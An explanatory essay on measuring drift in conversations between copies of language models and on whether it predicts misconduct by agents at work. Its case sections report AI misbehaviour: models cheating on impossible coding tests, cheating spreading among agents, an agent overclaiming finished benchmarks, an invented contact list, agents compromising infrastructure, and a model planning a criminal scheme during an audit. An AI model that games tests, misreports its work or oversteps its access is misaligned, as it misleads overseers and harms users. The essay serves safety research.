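A judge model can score messages for traits researchers have named. Besides scoring agreement, Ko and Geiping's judge divided each message among eight kinds of argumentative move, such as rebuttal, concession and comment on the conversation itself. These scores are easier to interpret than embeddings and show the direction of drift, but they cover only the traits researchers defined.

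Measurements of drift also depend on the judge. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulated societies, had six models decide whether the prompts in published studies steered agents toward the expected result. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 28% of the studies free of such steering, while Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 73% free of it. The models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that is a copy of the model under study may also share its blind spots.

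Researchers can instead question the agents directly. Ko and Geiping used two versions of their questionnaire, one asking for the agent's own stance on a statement and the other asking how correct the statement was. The results were very similar, which means the assigned roles either had little influence on the answers or influenced both versions. A questionnaire shows clearly which way an agent's stance shifts, but the experiment with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed that it is only a rough guide to what the agent would do.

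Asking questions can also change the conversation if the question and answer stay in the context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in an early study of persona drift, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds with different system prompts, such as instructions to be joyful or to reply in French. Afterwards they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and generated a new answer, leaving the original conversation unchanged. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

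In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the tested copy gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. The model is long out of date, but the method still works and can be used with any of the measures described here.

### Counting what agents do

Rates of task success or rule-breaking come closest to what an operator cares about. They require rules clear enough for an observer to recognise a violation. In the first season of its simulated worlds, Emergence AI gave every agent the same prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, so the counts of violations are comparable between worlds. It also ran each configuration several times. The exact numbers varied, but the overall pattern for each configuration was consistent.

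The main weakness of measuring drift by the rate of serious violations is that they may be rare. If one chain in a hundred ends in a break-in, there is a 37% chance that a test of 100 chains will include none. The rate also stays at zero until an agent breaks a rule, even if agents are becoming more willing to break one. Trait scores or questionnaires may give an earlier warning if they predict violations.

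### Directions in a model's activations

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's usual character, the helpful assistant, from the other characters it can play.

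Researchers had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and then again as the ordinary assistant. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average over all the roles. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a number that is lower when the model is less like the ordinary assistant.

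Lu and colleagues then followed conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user expressed emotional distress or pressed them about their own awareness.

Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, not on where the model was before. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. When two copies talk, however, the latest message is the other copy's output, so drift could still accumulate through the messages.

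In a separate test, Lu and colleagues set a model's position on the axis with a role prompt and then asked a harmful question. Models gave harmful answers more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance doesn't fully explain the harmful answers, because the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon answered harmfully more often. The axis also has a causal effect on behaviour. In two of the models, keeping activations from falling below a typical assistant level cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability.

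When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. This resembles the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, but the study included neither Claude nor conversations between copies. The models it tested were also well behind the best of their time, and none used extended reasoning.

The axis would probably miss some dangerous drift. Technical requests keep a model near the assistant end, so an agent could break rules during a programming task and still look like an ordinary assistant on this measure.

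### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes combining many measures into one number, the Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B

R stands for response consistency, T for tool-use patterns, C for coordination between agents, and B for "behavioral boundaries". Each is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. B, for example, averages scores for output length, new kinds of error, and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline. The index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions.

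Rath simulated 847 workflows, modelled on how GPT-4 and two Claude models behave, and reports that drift cuts task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. The "expert" labels of correct answers were also generated artificially. Rath states this in the methods section, but the list of limitations refers to data from financial services and 18-month observation windows, which could lead a reader to think the data came from real systems. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much harm drift does.

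The index can stay high even when agents behave badly. If B fell to 0 while the other measures stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and there would be no alarm, even though people constantly had to correct the agents. An agent that broke rules from the start would also score well if it kept breaking them in the same way. A separate figure for each measure would be more useful than the total.

### Isolating the effect of exchange

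An instance that talks to a copy of itself also writes a great deal of text and then rereads it. To find out what the partner adds, researchers need a lone instance that writes for equally many turns under the same prompt. They can then subtract:

effect of exchange = (after − before, with a partner) − (after − before, alone)

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran this comparison on copies of Qwen3-122B. Groups of eight agents had to divide a budget, for community grants in one scenario and for retraining workers in the other. Half of each group received one private briefing and half received another. In one condition, agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds with partners who had the same briefing. In a second, agents wrote privately for 30 rounds, using the same number of model calls. In a third, agents did nothing.

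Before and after, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Zheng and colleagues added up the absolute changes in its five trait scores.

| Between the two questionnaires | Change, grants scenario | Change, retraining scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with other agents | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Wrote alone | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Did nothing | 0.762 | 0.713 |

Their main result compares agents that talked with agents that did nothing, a difference of about 0.92 in the first scenario and 0.91 in the second. Writing without a partner produces about three quarters of that difference. Agents that talked differed from agents that wrote alone by 0.23 and 0.20, and neither difference is statistically significant. Each scenario had eight runs of talking agents and five of lone agents, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the exchange itself. The result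 fits the finding of Kong and colleagues that a single instance talking to itself narrows in much the same way as a group.

The last row shows why a baseline is needed. Agents that did nothing still appeared to drift by more than 0.7, because their answers varied at random and the measure counts every difference as a change. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature 0, this drift disappeared, but the agents that had talked still changed by more than 1 point.

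The signed scores show more about the direction of drift. Compared with agents that did nothing, those in the grants scenario became more extraverted and more neurotic, and those in the retraining scenario became less agreeable and less open. The same model thus drifted in different directions depending on the subject, as one would expect if conditions determine the direction.

As with relays, researchers need many separate chains from each of several starting points. Eight agents that have talked to one another don't count as eight chains, because each has influenced the others. In this experiment's most extreme case, eight agents gave only about as much information as four independent ones.

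A lone instance isn't a perfect control, because a monologue may invite more reflection than a chat does. Another control could feed an instance messages that a copy wrote in another conversation, so that it reads a partner's words without the partner responding to it. Comparing this with a live conversation would show how much of the drift depends on each copy reacting to the other.

### Direction, speed and end point

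Comparing only the start and the end of a chain can't show whether it is still moving. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fit a line to the change from each turn to the next:

change = a + c × present level

This is the feedback model again, with a in place of b and c equal to g − 1. The sign of the predicted change gives the direction of drift at any level. If c is negative, the chain settles at −a/c, where the predicted change is zero. It gets there faster as c moves from 0 toward −1.

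Dongre and colleagues measured drift by how much a model's probabilities for the next words differed from GPT-4.1's, given the same conversation. They found that drift fluctuated around a stable value instead of growing steadily. Reminding Llama-3.1-8B of the user's goal lowered its estimated stable value from 20.4 to 17.6.

Their method is biased toward finding a limit. When one reading is high by chance, the next is usually lower, which makes c negative even if nothing is pulling the chain back. A quantity that wanders freely will also often produce a negative c in a record of only eight or ten turns. Comparing chains with different starting points, as in the DolphinMixtral experiment, is a stronger test.

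### When the prompt produces the result

Even a well-controlled measurement can mislead if the prompt tells the agents how to behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* examined 576 simulations from 350 papers, and on average its six judges found steering instructions in about half of them. In one study of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. When the audit's researchers reran the study without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56% to 33%.

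*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports a rerun of a telephone game in which the original prompt told each agent to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Copies of GPT-3.5 relayed 20 texts over 15 hops, five times each, under three sets of instructions. Messages lost their similarity to the original significantly faster when the prompt didn't ask for accuracy. When the prompt asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible, the rate of loss was not significantly different from the rate with no instruction about accuracy. The paper concludes that the fidelity in the original study came from the prompt. The first comparison supports that conclusion. The second is weaker evidence because the test came fairly close to significance (p = 0.079), so it doesn't show that the two conditions were alike.

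The audit mainly concerns claims about human society and exempts some studies of how machines themselves behave. But steering matters in those studies too, because researchers can't attribute a change to the exchange between instances if they requested that change in the prompt. They can easily check for this by removing the suspect instruction and then reversing it.

Neutral wording doesn't help if the model can identify the experiment. Six recent models, given only the instructions from the 576 simulations, correctly identified the purpose in 65% of cases. Earlier models did so in 51% of cases in a pilot review of 39 papers, though part of the difference may come from the choice of papers. A model that identifies a test of group polarization may produce the textbook result because it is the expected one, and none of the measures above would distinguish this from drift.

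## Whether drift in free conversation predicts behaviour at work

A developer can easily connect two instances of a model and let them talk for thirty turns before giving it any tools. If drift in these conversations predicted how the model would behave in a long-running job, they would be a useful safety test.

Those who expect drift in free conversation to predict behaviour at work argue that a model has the same dispositions in both settings. A team of agents, like an idle pair, also has no person to keep steering the conversation. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed using repeated exchanges to bring out biases too subtle for ordinary tests. Those who disagree say that work interrupts the feedback between copies, because an agent reads files, error messages and customer requests that its copy didn't write, and it stops when the job is done.

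In the feedback model with b = 0.02 and g = 1.1, a leaning reaches 3.3 after 30 turns. If neutral input from outside reduces what carries over from each turn by a fifth, g falls to 0.88 and the leaning levels off at 0.17. If the job ends after seven turns, the leaning only reaches 0.19, even without outside input. But some outside input isn't neutral, such as a test that keeps reporting failure and pushes the agent in the same direction every time.

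### Bliss during assigned tasks

In automated alignment tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. The model still entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In free conversation, most pairs had reached spiritual themes by turn 30, so having a task or role apparently made the state much rarer.

In Anthropic's published example, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. Early on, Claude planned a criminal network with darknet nodes and a scheme for disguising cryptocurrency payments. Later it wrote that fully understanding the system had fulfilled the system's purpose, and it finished with Zen phrases such as "The gateless gate stands open." The conversation drifted away from the harmful task and did not escalate. If the task had been legitimate, the same drift would have left the operator's work unfinished.

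A long exchange with an auditor is also closer to free conversation than most jobs, because the model can keep talking after the scenario has ended. The 13% figure is therefore good evidence that an assigned role doesn't always break the loop, but weaker evidence about agents that work mainly with files and tools.

### A shop's overnight conversations

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a case with real customers. In the experiment's second phase, an agent called Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices, and another agent, Seymour Cash, was its chief executive. Both ran on the same model, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back on a Slack channel for agents.

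Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius promised an ultimate final response and listed "ultimate completion metrics", including expansion to four continents. The ecstatic tone and repeated final messages also occur in free conversations, but here the agents were still talking about the shop.

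The timing fits the idea that outside input breaks the loop. The agents presumably had few customers at night, so they had little to read except each other's messages.

Anthropic doesn't say what these conversations cost the business. The shops did better in the second phase and rarely had a loss-making week. After Cash became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite Cash's leadership.

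Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. That disposition could explain both their generosity to customers by day and their praise for each other at night. Supporters of transfer expect this kind of link, but Anthropic did not test it.

It is unclear whether a free-conversation test would have predicted the overnight talk, because Anthropic doesn't say which model was running on those nights. Sonnet 4 usually talked about consciousness when left idle, but by the 4.5 generation conversations no longer ended in bliss. More forceful prompts eventually stopped the spiritual talk, so the tendency did not persist under all instructions.

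### Loops in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several developers, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents developed habits over time that overrode their instructions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong place and recorded the failures in its memory as faults in the system, which led it to expect more faults. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help.

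Agents also reinforced each other's mistakes. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the others agreed that it existed, and the search for it wasted more than eight hours.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both often reached bliss in free conversation, and both took part in the Village, but none of the loops Tekofsky describes there was mystical. Opus 4's characteristic fault in the Village was exaggeration. For example, it claimed to have completed over 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. These observations count against the idea that a free-conversation end state will reappear in any long-running system.

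But the comparison has two weaknesses. The Village has only one instance of each model, so copies of the same model never talk to each other. And according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the agents run for four hours each weekday, so they have no idle nights like those in the shop.

Later models were less prone to these loops. GPT-5.2 did not abandon its goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without expressing distress. Agents also coached one another out of "persistence loops" during a week when their goal was to give each other therapy, according to a summary published by AI Digest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which carries a warning about possible errors. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* include similar problems, with some agents stuck in loops of actions and some consuming resources without control.

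### Mirroring in negotiations

A mechanism could carry over from free conversation to work even if the end state doesn't. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, looked for mirroring in more than 2,500 conversations between agents with assigned roles. Most were negotiations between a customer agent and a seller agent with different goals, such as getting a good price for a hotel room and maximising the hotel's revenue. An agent echoes when it abandons its role and starts speaking or deciding as if it had its partner's. In one case, the customer's agent proposed a package the way a hotel would, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

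Rates of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Echoing typically began after seven or more turns, and customers did it more often than sellers. Models that reasoned before answering still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and letting them reason for longer made no difference. Telling agents to represent only their own side reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Requiring structured responses cut the rate to 9%.

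Ordinary success measures did not reveal the problem, because about 93% of the conversations ended in a deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues searched for echoing only in those conversations. A customer's agent that has begun to adopt the hotel's perspective can still book a room, but perhaps on poor terms.

The negotiation results are some of the best evidence that models still influence each other when they have a task. They don't show that the worst models could have been identified from free conversation, and one comparison suggests they couldn't have been. Gemini 2.5 Flash frequently echoed its partner in every type of negotiation. But in the debates run by Ko and Geiping, its last messages were no closer to its partner's than if each model had talked to a copy of itself. This comparison is only weak evidence because the two measures differ.

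### How much the prompt and harness change

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure was a hundredfold lower with the production prompt and harness of Codex, its coding agent, than with the light, generic prompts it gives research models in tests. The Codex prompt encourages models to stay within bounds. The result suggests that an agent's prompt and harness can greatly affect its behaviour.

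OpenAI says only that the tendency "can" fall this far, and it doesn't give the underlying rates, so the usual reduction may be smaller. Still, the result supports Haldar's view in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the incident was more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Haldar notes that the prompt and harness were intentionally permissive. If the same weights can behave so differently in two harnesses, the rate of misconduct measured in one is weak evidence of the rate in the other, and a free conversation has hardly any harness.

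An experiment by Anthropic shows that a prompt can help some models and not others, so free-conversation tests may not even rank models correctly by their risk at work. The ranking would hold if a good harness made every model a hundred times safer, and a correct ranking could be enough to make the tests useful. In the experiment, models received programming tasks that were impossible because of a hidden fault, such as a broken test. Some runs included an instruction to write a general solution. A classifier counted how often the models cheated, for example by writing code that only appeared to pass.

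| Model | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 looked identical without the instruction, but Opus 4 cheated almost three times as often as Sonnet 4 when given it. A test run only without the instruction would have missed this difference.

Some misconduct, such as cheating on a test, can't appear in free conversation because two copies with no task have nothing to gain from it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. The task gave the agents a behaviour to copy, so it didn't break the feedback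 loop between them.

The escalation of July 2026 doesn't resemble any known end state of free conversation. The closest is the exchange in which Claude Sonnet and Grok wrote a prompt meant to recruit other AIs, but those were two different models, and they had no tools. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently in free conversation than under pressure. Two copies left alone drew up plans for professional growth, but in Payne's war games the model launched a nuclear campaign just before a deadline.

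Supporters of transfer can answer that one disposition may look different in different settings. A model that agrees too readily might praise a copy of itself in free conversation and obey another agent's "GO" during an attack. This is plausible, but it needs testing on models whose behaviour at work isn't yet known.

### Why agent pipelines fail

Drift is one of several common causes of failure in systems of agents. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAST, a taxonomy of failures based on 1,600 run records from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of the time.

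MAST has no category called drift. The closest is task derailment, in which agents stray from their assignment, and it made up 7.4% of the recorded failures. Other categories that might involve drift are repeating steps (15.7%), restarting a conversation (2.2%) and disobeying an assigned role (1.5%). The four add up to 26.8%, which is a generous estimate of drift because an agent can derail or leave its role in a single step. Most of the other failures were more ordinary, such as not recognising that a task was finished (12.4%) or acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%).

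Repetition may not cause failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents carrying out investigations and found that those running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. If repetition is excluded, the total for MAST falls to 11.1%.

Mutual influence plays a larger part when agents debate. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. They found that the agents failed to recover from mistakes in 94.9% of these debates and that there was a problem with how they reached consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is unsurprising, since a group that gives a wrong answer has almost always failed to correct something.

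Failed debates differed from 500 successful ones less in their initial errors than in how the agents handled those errors. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of debates in both groups, but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. They also stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

Early agreement is a kind of drift, unlike holding on to an idea that was wrong from the start. The taxonomy also has a label for "answer drift", which includes later discussion pulling agents away from a correct answer. One debate can have several labels, so the figures don't show what share of failures drift caused.

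Pitre and colleagues also provide evidence that outside information helps. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Early agreement and misunderstandings of the question also became less common. Some of this improvement must come from having the facts rather than from breaking a loop. Increasing the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures.

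These debates used open models, some very small, and the study left out agents that work for long periods through files or shared boards. Most of the failures in both taxonomies also concern poor work rather than dangerous acts such as breaking into a server. A model could drift often and do mediocre work without ever doing anything dangerous.

### What 200 clean conversations can rule out

Dangerous behaviour may be too rare for a small test to find. Suppose a developer runs 200 free conversations and none escalates. If each conversation escalates with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no escalation is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. By the usual 95% standard, then, the test can't rule out a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, about 15,000 in a million chains would escalate.

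The true rate could also be zero. n clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so the developer would need about 300,000 clean conversations to rule out a rate above one in 100,000.

Long jobs make the problem worse. If those 200 conversations had 30 turns each, the developer has seen 6,000 clean turns, which leaves open a risk of 0.05% per turn. Over a chain of 1,000 turns, that risk would compound to 39%. This assumes the risk stays constant, but drift could make later turns riskier than earlier ones.

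A protective harness makes misconduct rarer and therefore harder to measure. If a model breaks into other systems in 10% of runs with a light prompt but 0.1% with a production harness, a test of 200 runs with the harness has an 82% chance of finding no break-ins. A company with a million such runs should expect about 1,000. Testers can find more cases by using impossible tasks and long working times, but they then need to know how the rate under those conditions relates to the rate in normal use.

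### Testing the correlation

A direct test would score many models on drift in free conversation and on misconduct in a pipeline of agents, then check whether the two scores are correlated. Testing about 29 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. With nine models, the number in Anthropic's comparison of free conversations, the measured correlation would have to reach 0.67 to be statistically significant.

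The drift score should cover several traits, such as growing agreement, repetition and willingness to take risks. Researchers should choose these traits in advance so that they can't search the transcripts afterwards for whatever happens to match the misconduct. For the pipeline score, copies of each model would do the same jobs with the same tools, and some jobs would be impossible to finish without breaking a rule. Misconduct would have to be fairly common, because researchers can't detect a correlation if nearly every model scores zero.

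The jobs also need to be realistic. In their interview, Bowman and Fish discussed simulated scenarios in which Claude acted as if it were playing along with a story. In one, the model compiled evidence of wrongdoing and emailed it to an investigative reporter at an obviously made-up address. Bowman said that such transcripts predict real behaviour less well than people might think. If both scores come from artificial situations, they could correlate and still not predict what agents do in a real company.

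A correlation could also arise because newer models are better behaved in general. Models from one developer share training methods, so 29 models from four companies provide less evidence than 29 unrelated ones. Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing models of similar age and checking whether the pattern holds within each company.

Each model should also do the jobs alone, and again with a production harness. The solo runs matter most for deciding whether free conversation is worth testing, because they are an obvious alternative for predicting misconduct. If drift scores add nothing to the predictions from solo runs, developers would do better to spend the money on more tests of agents at work.
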